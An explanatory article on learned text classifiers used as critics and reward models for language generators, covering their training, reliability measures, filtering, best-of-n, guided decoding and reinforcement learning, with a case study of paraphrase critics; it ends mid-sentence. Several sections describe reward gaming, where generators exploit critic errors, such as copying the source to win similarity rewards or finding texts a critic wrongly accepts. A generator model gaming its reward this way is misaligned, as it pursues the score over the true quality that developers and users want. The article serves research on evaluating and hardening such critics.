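# Learned classifiers as critics of generated text: their reliability and how generators exploit them

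## What a learned critic is and how its score steers a generator

A learned critic is a text classifier trained on human judgements to score what another model writes. Researchers build critics because the standard they care about is usually human opinion (whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning, whether an article is neutral, whether a statement is plausible), and people cannot read the millions of texts that a language model produces during a training run. Researchers train the critic on a few thousand human labels, then use it in place of the annotators. Developers use its scores to discard bad outputs, send drafts back for rewriting, influence the choice of each word, or train the writing model itself.

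Papers use several names for such a classifier, including evaluator, verifier, discriminator and reward model. Reward models for chat systems usually learn from comparisons between two answers, whereas a critic in the narrower sense learns from accept-or-reject labels. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, "critic" has a different meaning, a function that predicts future reward during training. A language-model judge, unlike a reward model or a critic trained on labels, is a general model prompted to grade text without specific training for the task.

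### A paraphraser and its critic

A generator is a model that writes a draft *y* from an input *x*. Formally, it is a probability distribution π(*y* | *x*) over possible drafts. For example, a generator that paraphrases sentences might be given "The museum opens at nine, except on Mondays" and write "Every day but Monday, the museum opens at nine", which is valid. It might also write "The museum opens at nine on Mondays", which keeps nearly all the words but is invalid because it reverses the exception.

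The critic takes the pair (*x*, *y*) and returns a critic score *c*(*x*, *y*) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the draft is valid. Suppose the faithful draft scores 0.94 and the faulty one 0.71. If the developer accepts every draft that scores above 0.5, the faulty one is a false acceptance.

True quality is what the critic should measure, which in this case is whether careful human readers would agree that the two sentences mean the same. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, make the same distinction between a proxy reward, which a model learns from annotations, and a true reward, which often comes from human judgement. Scoring any number of drafts takes almost no effort, but people know the true quality only of the drafts they have read. Some experiments avoid the need for human readers by using a large "gold" reward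 model in their place and training a smaller critic to imitate it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits this set-up to Gao and colleagues.

### Training and thresholds

Training starts from pairs that annotators have labelled *h* = 1 for valid or *h* = 0 for invalid. The classifier is usually a pretrained language model with a small output layer, which reduces each pair to a single number *z*. The sigmoid function maps *z* to a score between 0 and 1, and the cross-entropy loss compares that score with the label:

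$$c=\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad L=-\left[h\log c+(1-h)\log(1-c)\right]$$

If *z* = 2, the score is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the annotator accepted the draft and 2.13 if the annotator rejected it. Gradient descent adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower the average loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to *z* is *c* − *h*, so confident mistakes produce the largest corrections.

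A critic may need only a modest number of labels. West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, built a critic of common-sense statements from 10,000 human judgements, one per statement, with 8,000 for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing. The labels limit what the score means, because a classifier that minimises cross-entropy learns how often annotators accepted texts of a given kind in the training data. For texts unlike any in that data, training does not ensure that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of acceptance.

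A threshold turns the score into a decision. Raising it lets through fewer bad drafts but also fewer good ones, so the right setting depends on which error does more harm. One method is to choose what share of known-bad samples may pass, find the threshold that gives that share on calibration data, and then check the resulting rates on held-out problems. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) applies this method to stored reward models. The check matters because a threshold looks better on the texts used to set it than on new ones.

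### Measures of reliability

Comparing the critic's decisions with human labels on *N* test texts gives four counts: valid texts accepted (VA), valid texts rejected (VR), invalid texts accepted (IA) and invalid texts rejected (IR). The common measures of a critic's decisions are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (VA + IR) / N | How often do critic and human agree? |
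| True-acceptance rate | VA / (VA + VR) | What share of good texts gets through? |
| False-acceptance rate | IA / (IA + IR) | What share of bad texts gets through? |
| Precision | VA / (VA + IA) | What share of accepted texts is good? |

Accuracy can favour the wrong critic when bad texts are rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 violate a policy. Judge B is right 90% of the time and Judge A 85%, but Judge B misses 36 violations and Judge A only 20. Judge A is therefore the better choice for keeping violations out, although it wrongly flags 133 responses to Judge B's 69. The paper recommends balanced accuracy, the mean of the true-acceptance rate and the true-rejection rate, because it does not change with the mix of good and bad texts in the test set. In a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, selecting by balanced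 accuracy found the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for plain accuracy.

Those ratios describe a critic at one threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes its ranking of texts at every threshold at once. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

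$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr[c^{+}>c^{-}]+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[c^{+}=c^{-}]$$

If three valid drafts score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40 and two invalid ones score 0.60 and 0.30, the valid draft scores higher in five of the six valid-invalid pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A critic that scored drafts at random would get about 0.5.

Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. Expected calibration error sorts texts into bins by score and averages the gap between the mean score in each bin and the share of its texts that are valid:

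$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\,\bar{h}_b-\bar{c}_b\,\right|$$

*n_b* is the number of texts in bin *b*, and the barred terms are the share of those texts that are valid and their mean score. If 200 drafts score 0.9 on average and only 140 are valid, the gap in that bin is 0.2. A critic can rank texts well and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every score from a well-calibrated critic ruins its calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged. A system that selects for high scores draws its texts from the top of the scale, so calibration error there matters more than the average error. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* therefore reports calibration on the selected answers alone.

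### How chance inflates agreement

"The critic agrees with people 85% of the time" is the commonest way to vouch for a critic, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many texts each side accepts. Suppose critic and human each accept 80%. If the critic handed out its acceptances at random, the two would still both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of texts and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for 68% agreement with no skill at all. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the critic covers, where *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* the agreement from chance:

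$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.85-0.68}{1-0.68}\approx 0.53$$

A critic that agrees with the human on 85% of texts can still have a false-acceptance rate of 37.5%. Out of 1,000 texts, the human rejects 200, and the two disagree on 150. Because they accept the same number of texts, half of the disagreements, or 75, are texts that the critic accepted and the human rejected. The false-acceptance rate is therefore 75 / 200.

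Similar rates of agreement can correspond to very different kappas. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a language-model judge matched human annotators on 86.7% of 180 comparisons with a kappa of 0.71, which implies chance agreement of only about 54%. The human raters of West and colleagues agreed slightly more often, 90.5% of the time, but most of the statements they rated were acceptable, and Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) was only 0.41. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern among language models that annotate medical advice, with high agreement and low kappa in a category where one label dominates.

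Collot and colleagues object that kappa drops toward zero when one class is rare, even for a classifier that handles the rare class well, and that consistency between two raters is the wrong target when the correct label is available. The objection is sound for comparing critics across test sets. But "correct" labels for meaning or neutrality come from people who disagree, so the kappa between humans is the natural comparison for these labels. If two annotators reach a kappa of only 0.5 with each other, a critic that reaches 0.5 against one of them matches that annotator as well as the other human does. It is safest to report the true- and false-acceptance rates together with the agreement between humans.

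### Filtering and best-of-n

A critic's score can steer a generator in four ways, which differ in how strongly they push toward text that the critic scores highly. Filtering pushes least, because the developer only discards the drafts that the critic rejects and does not change the generator.

Suppose the paraphrase critic accepts 90% of valid drafts and 20% of invalid ones, and we run it on 1,000 drafts from a good paraphraser and 1,000 from a poor one.

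| | Good paraphraser | Poor paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Valid drafts before filtering | 700 | 200 |
| Valid drafts accepted | 630 | 180 |
| Invalid drafts accepted | 60 | 160 |
| Precision | 630 / 690 = 91% | 180 / 340 = 53% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The critic has the same two error rates in both columns, and filtering helps in both. But one in eleven accepted texts is a bad paraphrase in the first system, compared with almost one in two in the second. Precision depends on both the critic and the generator, so a precision figure from one generator's output does not apply to another's. The last two rows show that the same is true of accuracy and kappa.

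The share of accepted drafts misleads for the same reason. It is 69% for the good paraphraser, close to the true 70%, and 34% for the poor one, far above the true 20%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation. With true-acceptance rate *q*₁, true-rejection rate *q*₀ and true share of valid texts θ, the expected accepted share *p* and its inversion are

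$$p=(q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta+(1-q_0),\qquad \hat{\theta}=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

For the poor paraphraser, the correction gives (0.34 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.2, which is the correct value. It works for any mix of good and bad drafts, provided the two rates are the same for every generator.

A critic's error rates often change with the generator. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's answers to problems with known solutions. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from the weak model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues measured these rates on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. Weak models tended to contradict themselves openly, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and reason consistently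 from it. If the paraphrase critic also let through 83% of a strong generator's errors, instead of 20%, its precision on 1,000 drafts, 700 of them valid, would be 72%, compared with 70% without a filter.

The verifiers in that experiment were prompted language models and the tasks had definite answers, so the size of the effect for a trained paraphrase classifier is an open question. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives a rule for measurement that applies whatever the size of the effect. The rate at which a verifier lets errors pass should be measured on errors from the generator it will check, because synthetic errors or another system's errors may not include the ones the verifier overlooks.

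Filtering trades quantity for quality. When West and colleagues used their critic to discard the lowest-scoring fifth of their machine-written statements, the share that human raters accepted rose from 78.5% to 88.4%. Keeping only the top-scoring 38% raised it to 96.4%. These figures come from new human ratings of the filtered text, so they are much better evidence than the critic's own scores would be.

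Best-of-n pushes harder. The generator writes *n* drafts for one input, and the system keeps the draft with the highest score. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a simpler variant that picks at random among the accepted drafts and counts a failure if there are none. With a probability *p* that a draft is valid, true-acceptance rate τ and false-acceptance rate *f*, each draft is both valid and accepted with probability *a* = τ*p*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*). The chance of ending with a valid text is then

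$$S_n=\frac{a}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^n\right]$$

For the poor paraphraser, *a* = 0.18 and *s* = 0.34. The success rate is 18% with one draft, 43% with four, and 53% with sixteen, after which more drafts add almost nothing. Sixteen drafts have a 97% chance of including a valid one, but the critic cannot reliably pick it out. With the filter, the success rate levels off at *a*/*s*, which is the filter's precision. Taking the top-scoring draft instead can beat this ceiling if valid drafts dominate the highest scores, but can fall below it if a few bad drafts outscore everything else.

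### Revision after a low score

Selection can only choose among drafts the generator has already written. In revision, the generator or a separate model rewrites a draft that receives a low score.

Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, train a separate corrector to improve a generator's outputs. The generator first samples several outputs for each input, and a value function, which may be a classifier's score, rates them. The corrector then trains on pairs of outputs for the same input, learning to turn the lower-rated one into the higher-rated one. After training, it can revise a draft repeatedly. Adding the corrector improved on the generator alone, even when the corrector was much smaller than the generator. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), which reviews the method, notes that a corrector can also revise the outputs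 of a larger generator than the one it trained with.

When a system rewrites a text once and keeps the new version only if its score rises, the process resembles best-of-n with two drafts. Repeating the process increases the pressure toward higher scores, since each round starts from the highest-scoring text so far. Using a trained corrector increases it further, because training builds the critic's scoring patterns, including its errors, into the corrector's weights.

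### Guided decoding

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and guided decoding brings the score into each of those choices. In Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, the critic is a predictor that takes an unfinished text and estimates whether the completed text will have the desired attribute. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token given that the text will be valid is proportional to the generator's own probability multiplied by the predictor's estimate:

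$$P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,\text{valid})\;\propto\;P(\text{valid}\mid y_{\le t},x)\;\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Suppose the source sentence is "The train often runs late" and the paraphraser has written "The train is". For the next word, it gives "always" a probability of 0.5, "frequently" 0.3 and "sometimes" 0.2. The predictor estimates the chance of a valid paraphrase at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6 for the three words. Multiplying each word's two probabilities and rescaling the results gives 0.11, 0.61 and 0.27, so "frequently" is now the most likely next word. An ordinary critic cannot make these predictions because it was trained only on complete sentences.

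PPLM, which *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022) uses as a baseline, changes the generator's internal activations rather than adjusting its output probabilities directly. It follows the gradient that raises both the classifier's probability and the language model's. Both methods keep the generator's weights fixed, so switching off the critic restores the original model.

### Reinforcement learning

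Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The critic score becomes a reward, *r*(*x*, *y*), and training adjusts the generator's parameters θ so that its drafts earn more of it on average. The usual method is the policy gradient, which in its simplest form is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\right],\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta J$$

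The generator samples a draft, the critic scores it, and the update raises the log-probability of every token in the draft in proportion to the score, with step size η. Implementations usually subtract a baseline, such as the average score, from each draft's score. If the average is 0.6, a draft that scores 0.9 becomes more likely and one that scores 0.4 becomes less likely. This method assigns credit crudely because every word in a draft gets the same score, whether the word is good or bad.

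A generator can train on a learned critic's scores without reference answers. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Paraphrase Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that once the evaluator exists, their early paraphraser can train on source sentences alone. This makes the supply of training material practically unlimited, which also gives the generator practically unlimited chances to find outputs that the critic wrongly accepts.

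Developers therefore add a penalty for straying from the starting model, π_ref:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when the two models give every text the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β scales the penalty. If training has made a draft ten times as likely as it was, the log-ratio is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23, which reduces a critic score of 0.9 to 0.67. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the term is included because a generator trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Typical implementations add the score at the end of the text but apply the penalty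 at each token. *Unsupervised Contextual Paraphrase Generation using Lexical Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Garg, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) used this penalised reward for a customer-service paraphraser.

The objective has an exact solution, which shows what the penalty can and cannot do. The best generator multiplies the starting probability of each text by exp(*r*/β) and rescales:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

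If the poor paraphraser's reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, setting β = 0.5 multiplies the probability of each accepted draft relative to each rejected one by e² ≈ 7.4. The critic's acceptance rate rises from 34% to 79%, but the share of drafts that are valid rises only from 20% to 43%, while the share that are false acceptances rises from 16% to 37%. Both shares rise because the formula applies the same factor to good and bad drafts with the same score. As β approaches zero, the valid share rises only to 53%, the precision of the filter.

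That calculation is optimistic about the critic, because it considers only the starting model's drafts and fixes the false-acceptance rate at 20%. A real critic gives graded scores, and training moves the generator toward the texts that score highest, including some that the starting model would almost never have written and no annotator has labelled. How often critics accept bad texts of this kind is mostly unknown. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, finds that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. It warns that these rates may understate the exploitable errors a generator encounters in training, although no one has yet measured the difference directly during reinforcement learning.

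## Judging whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning

A paraphrase critic's estimate of whether two sentences mean the same thing depends on its training pairs, especially those that annotators rejected as paraphrases. If most of the rejected pairs share few words, a classifier can be accurate on this data just by measuring word overlap, and its scores then do little to push a generator to preserve meaning.

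### Training pairs and word overlap

The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), one of the oldest training sets, has 5,801 sentence pairs. Heuristics and a classifier selected likely paraphrases, and human judges accepted 67% of them. Quora Question Pairs is much larger, with about 400,000 pairs, and its negative examples are mostly related questions. In only about 1,000 pairs do both questions contain exactly the same words, and 80% of those pairs are paraphrases, so the set has very few examples to teach a classifier that word order can change the meaning.

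Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built the *PAWS* dataset to fill that gap. Their program swaps words of the same type within a sentence, such as two place names, and keeps the result if a language model assigns it nearly the same probability as the original. Most swaps change the meaning, so they also translated sentences into German and back, which usually preserves it. Five people judged each pair, and the final set contains the 108,463 pairs on which at least four agreed.

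The table shows why overlap misleads. The first three pairs come from PAWS, and the fourth is an example that Li and colleagues give.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Words of the first found in the second | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights from New York to Florida | Flights from Florida to New York | 6 of 6 | No |
| Can a bad person become good? | Can a good person become bad? | 6 of 6 | No |
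| Flights from New York to Florida | Flights to Florida from NYC | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| how far is Earth from Sun | what is the distance between Sun and Earth | 3 of 6 | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier on Quora pairs and tested them on ordinary and scrambled Quora questions. They then added about 12,000 scrambled pairs to the training data. Three of the six show the pattern:

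| Classifier | Ordinary Quora pairs | Scrambled pairs | Scrambled pairs, after training on some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (mostly ignores order) | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Decomposable attention (matches words across sentences) | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| BERT (pretrained, reads whole sentences) | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

About 31% of the scrambled Quora pairs are paraphrases, so a classifier that labeled every pair a paraphrase would have done almost as well as BERT did before the extra training. BERT's accuracy on ordinary question pairs stayed at 90.5% after that training. The bag-of-words model barely improved because it has no information about word order.

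### Ten tests of a paraphrase classifier

Training a classifier on scrambled pairs fixes one weakness but does not make it good at judging paraphrases in general. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) showed this with ten datasets grouped into three kinds of test.

Three of the datasets mix paraphrases with non-paraphrases: MRPC, PAWS-X (PAWS test pairs in seven languages) and STS-H. STS-H is a new set of 338 pairs from a benchmark that rates similarity from 0 to 5, and all of them score between 4 and 5.

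Five datasets contain no paraphrases, so a classifier is wrong whenever it accepts a pair as a paraphrase. Three of them, SNLI, ANLI and XNLI, come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Michail and colleagues kept only the neutral and contradictory pairs from these. The other two, STS and SICK, supply pairs that human raters scored 3 or below for similarity or relatedness.

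The last two datasets contain only paraphrases, so every rejection is an error. One consists of equivalent sentences from the guidelines for Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that gives sentences with the same meaning the same structure. The other pairs up versions of the same text written for different reading levels, so its labels are noisier.

Michail and colleagues tested XLM-R, a multilingual encoder they trained on English PAWS pairs, and Llama 3 Instruct, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. They asked Llama 3 whether two sentences were "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content". All figures below are error percentages.

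| Test set | Pairs | XLM-R trained on PAWS | Llama 3, "paraphrases" | Llama 3, "semantically equivalent" | Llama 3, "expressing the same content" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 14,000 | 15.2 | 44.7 | 40.7 | 38.1 |
| STS-H | 338 | 54.1 | 56.2 | 37.6 | 41.7 |
| MRPC | 1,730 | 33.4 | 23.6 | 45.9 | 37.5 |
| SNLI | 6,632 | 32.4 | 7.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| ANLI | 798 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| XNLI | 16,700 | 26.7 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
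| STS, scores 0–3 | 706 | 46.6 | 12.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| SICK, scores up to 3 | 2,305 | 37.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| AMR guidelines | 167 | 31.4 | 9.0 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| Reading levels | 600 | 5.3 | 14.7 | 47.3 | 37.5 |
| **Mean, mixed sets** | | 34.2 | 41.5 | 41.4 | 39.1 |
| **Mean, no paraphrases** | | 30.0 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| **Mean, only paraphrases** | | 18.3 | 11.8 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| **Mean of the three** | | 27.5 | 20.9 | 27.9 | 25.7 |

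XLM-R misjudges 15.2% of the pairs in PAWS-X and only about 6% of the English ones, but it misjudges 54.1% of the 338 closely similar pairs. Only 109 of those 338 are paraphrases, so a program that rejected every pair would misjudge 32%, and every system in the table has a higher error rate than that. On MRPC, XLM-R does no better than a program that accepts every pair, which would misjudge 33%.

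XLM-R wrongly accepts 46.6% of STS pairs as paraphrases, the highest error rate among the five datasets that contain no paraphrases (the mean is 30.0%). The sentences in these pairs differ clearly in meaning, so with XLM-R as the critic, a generator could change the meaning of its source substantially and still pass almost half the time.

Michail and colleagues suspected that PAWS contains too many difficult pairs, so they replaced some of its negative examples with random sentence pairs. Replacing a quarter of them lowered the overall error from 27.5% to 26.3%. Replacing three quarters raised it to 36.8%, and the classifier then accepted 85.3% of the dissimilar STS pairs as paraphrases. Plausibly, a classifier trained mostly on unrelated negatives learns to label any pair on the same topic as a paraphrase. The classifier also did worse with labels from Llama 3 than with the original human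 labels. Michail and colleagues did not find a definite cause for the poor generalisation.

The Llama 3 results depend heavily on one phrase in the prompt. Asking about "semantically equivalent" sentences instead of "paraphrases" cut false acceptances from 9.3% to 1.2% but raised false rejections from 11.8% to 41.0%. This works much like raising a classifier's threshold, except that nobody can tell in advance how much a new phrase will change the error rates. Adding four example pairs from PAWS to the "paraphrases" prompt also made the model stricter, with 2.1% false acceptances and 31.6% false rejections.

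The model made some errors with all three wordings of the prompt. Each time, it rejected "The girl was saddened by the disaster" as a paraphrase of "The disaster saddened the girl", and it accepted a pair in which one sentence denied that a threat came from sleeper cells and the other called them the only significant threat.

Llama 3 8B was a small model even in 2024, and Michail and colleagues ran it in a compressed form, but later judges have also been sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares judges' verdicts under several rewordings of the same grading prompt. The verdicts were inconsistent across the rewordings, even though human annotators largely agreed that the rewordings set the same task (kappa 0.78).

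Newer equivalence checks can look much better on easier material. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators reviewed 1,072 reworded test questions that an automatic pipeline had kept, and agreed with it on 96.9% to 98.0% of them, depending on the benchmark. These figures measure precision but not how many good rewordings the pipeline rejected, since the annotators saw only what it had accepted. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes a check with identical pair counts on the same three benchmarks, so it is probably not independent evidence. It also tries a stricter filter, which keeps a rewording only if every language-model judge accepts it.

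Agreement is lower when a judge must rate how close meanings are. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) tests a judge that scores how similar in meaning the five responses in a list are. The judge's score matched the consensus of two experts on 66% of 100 lists and was within one point on 91%. Its weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.79.

### What "same meaning" leaves undecided

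People disagree about paraphrase too. A researcher in semantics and a student independently labelled the 338 closely similar pairs in PARAPHRASUS, with a kappa of 0.63. They disagreed on 56 pairs and settled 43 of them by discussion. Michail and colleagues labelled the other 13 as non-paraphrases, reasoning that it is easier to argue for a difference in meaning than to prove that none exists. Some of the errors counted against a critic on this set therefore involve pairs that two careful readers could not settle.

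The raters of PAWS agreed far more often. Individual labels matched the majority on 92.0% of swapped Quora pairs and 94.7% of swapped Wikipedia pairs, before Zhang and colleagues removed the contested ones. A swap usually makes an obvious change, as with the flights to Florida. One contested pair consisted of the question of why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries reversed. Three of the five raters rejected it as a paraphrase. The difference is the same in either order, but the order changes which century's music needs explaining.

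A stricter definition removes some of this doubt. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (Nighojkar and Licato, 2021) counts two sentences as paraphrases if and only if each follows from the other. By this test, a summary is not a paraphrase, because the full sentence does not follow from the shorter one. But what follows from a sentence depends on what the reader knows. "In Fort Lauderdale" implies "in Fort Lauderdale, Florida" only for someone who knows where the city is. The test is also hard to apply to questions, which are neither true nor false.

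Li and colleagues used a looser, practical standard, asking human raters to imagine they had posted the question and judge how useful an answer to the reworded version would be. A rewording that lost a minor detail scored 4 out of 5, but it could still fail the two-way test. Developers have to choose a standard before collecting labels, because the critic will learn whichever one the annotators apply.

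Nighojkar and Licato used their definition to collect hard examples. They paid people to rewrite sentences so that the meaning stayed the same but the form changed as much as possible. The payment in dollars for each submission was

$$\text{reward}=\frac{m}{\left(1+e^{5b}\right)^2}$$

where *m* is 1 if an inference model judges that each sentence follows from the other, and 0 otherwise. The quantity *b* is the pair's score on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity, so less similar wording earns more, up to one dollar.

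Nighojkar and Licato collected 5,007 human-written sentence pairs. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on paraphrases from Twitter and measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guesses and 1 for perfect decisions. The classifier scored 0.358 on the MRPC dataset but only 0.218 on the test portion of the new pairs. Adding human-written pairs and a larger machine-written set to its training data raised its score on the new test pairs to 0.525.

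Part of that gain may come from learning the inference model's tendencies, because that model, not people, produced the labels. It classified "Fracture a leg!" as a paraphrase of "Break a leg!" and rejected the Fort Lauderdale pair.

Participants could also exploit the payment scheme, because they could check the reward for a sentence before submitting it and revise as often as they liked. This put them in the position of a generator working against a fixed critic. One participant changed "Treatment successful." to "The treatment was succesful." (misspelling in the original). BLEURT gave this near-copy a score of −0.871, which would suggest that the two sentences had little in common. At that score, the paraphrase is worth 97 cents under the payment formula.

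### A generator trained on an evaluator's scores

Li and colleagues built one of the first paraphrasers to learn from a trained critic, which they call an evaluator. Training had three steps:

1. The generator learned to predict each word of human-written paraphrases. It could write a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the source.
2. The evaluator learned to separate paraphrases from non-paraphrases. In the main experiment, it trained on 100,000 positive and 160,000 negative Quora pairs. It identified 87% of Quora pairs correctly.
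3. The generator trained by policy gradient, with the evaluator's scores as the reward.

Li and colleagues estimated a separate reward for each word by having the generator finish the sentence four times from that position and averaging the evaluator's scores. They also replaced raw scores with ranks within each batch, which made training more stable.

In this first variant, the evaluator stays fixed during step 3. A second variant needs no labelled non-paraphrases and trains the evaluator and generator alternately. For a source *x*, a human paraphrase *y* and a machine paraphrase *ŷ*, the evaluator *M* minimises

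$$\max\left(0,\;1-\zeta+M(x,\hat{y})-M(x,y)\right)$$

Here ζ measures the word overlap between *ŷ* and *y*. For the loss to be zero, the human version must outscore the machine version by a full point if they share no words, but by only 0.2 if ζ is 0.8. The required lead shrinks as the generator's output gets closer to the human version.

Human raters then scored outputs for 300 source sentences, with two raters for each paraphrase. They rated relevance (closeness to the source's meaning) and fluency from 1 to 5. In Quora-I, the same question could appear in both training and test pairs. Quora-II had no such overlap and half as many training pairs.

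| System | Quora-I relevance | Quora-I fluency | Quora-II relevance | Quora-II fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before reinforcement learning | 3.23 | 4.55 | 2.34 | 2.96 |
| Reward from word overlap with a reference | 3.56 | 4.61 | 2.58 | 3.14 |
| Fixed evaluator | 4.08 | 4.67 | 3.20 | 3.48 |
| Alternately trained evaluator | 4.07 | 4.69 | 2.80 | 3.53 |
| Human paraphrases | 4.69 | 4.95 | 4.68 | 4.90 |

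Training with the fixed evaluator raised relevance from 3.23 to 4.08 on Quora-I, more than half the distance to human paraphrases. The raters' kappa was only 0.44, so any single rating is unreliable, but averages over 300 sentences are much steadier. The gains over the baselines were also statistically significant. This is good evidence that a fixed critic can produce real improvements in a generator's output, at least over a training run of this length.

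The results are weaker evidence on whether a fixed evaluator is better than an updated one, because differences in training data could explain them. Training with the fixed evaluator gave higher relevance scores on Quora-II (3.20 against 2.80), but that evaluator had learned from 160,000 labelled non-paraphrases that were not used to train the updated one. On a noisier Twitter dataset, where the fixed evaluator had only 50,000 labelled pairs to learn from, the alternately trained variant scored slightly higher on every automatic measure.

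The evaluator's 87% accuracy may also overstate how well it judged meaning. It was a decomposable attention model, a type that scored 87.8% on ordinary Quora pairs but 33.3% on scrambled ones in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues gave theirs extra information about word positions, which may have helped, but they could not test it on PAWS, which did not yet exist. Some of the generators' outputs changed the facts. For example, the alternately trained variant turned a question about making 2,000 dollars in one week into one about making 2,000 rupees.

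### Why copying defeats a similarity reward

The simplest way to preserve the meaning of a sentence is to repeat it, so an exact copy correctly gets a critic's highest score for sameness of meaning. Using that score as the whole reward is a mistake, because a paraphrase also has to change the wording.

Li and colleagues' reward has no term for new wording, and their human raters scored only relevance and fluency. Under the rating guidelines, a copy of a well-written question would score 5 on both. Some of the rise from 3.23 to 4.08 could therefore come from outputs that stayed closer to the source, but the ratings cannot show how much.

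The usual automatic measures are not enough to judge a paraphrase. *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation* (Sancheti, Srinivasan and Rudinger, 2022) included a baseline that returns its input unchanged. It scored 51.4 on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference paraphrase, and beat every trained system tested. On iBLEU, a version designed to penalise copying, it still scored 21.1, compared with 14.4 for the paper's main system.

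One remedy is to reward a paraphraser for differing from the original. Garg and colleagues rewarded their customer-service paraphraser with the average of four scores: similarity to the original reply, fit with the conversation, fluency, and 1 minus the BLEU overlap with the original. Two annotators also rated 200 samples from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Automatic score before and after reinforcement learning | Human rating before and after |
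|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.732 → 0.671 | 3.55 → 3.74 |
| Fit with the conversation | 0.731 → 0.726 | 3.88 → 4.00 |
| Difference in wording | 0.560 → 0.742 | 3.37 → 3.83 |
| Fluency | 0.867 → 0.873 | 4.60 → 4.44 |

Garg and colleagues conclude that their metric agrees with the annotators, and both overall averages rise. But on three of the four components, the automatic scores and the annotators' ratings moved in opposite directions. Most of these changes are small compared with the spread of the ratings, so they don't prove the scorers were wrong. Still, they show that a combined reward can move with human opinion overall even when its parts don't. The fall in automatic similarity may just reflect the new wording, since annotators thought the meaning had become slightly closer.

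### Cut-offs and entailment scores

Sancheti and colleagues went further, with a system called ERAP that controls how a paraphrase relates to its source. A user can ask for an equivalent sentence, a more general one that follows from the source, or a more specific one from which the source follows. The reward for a complete paraphrase is
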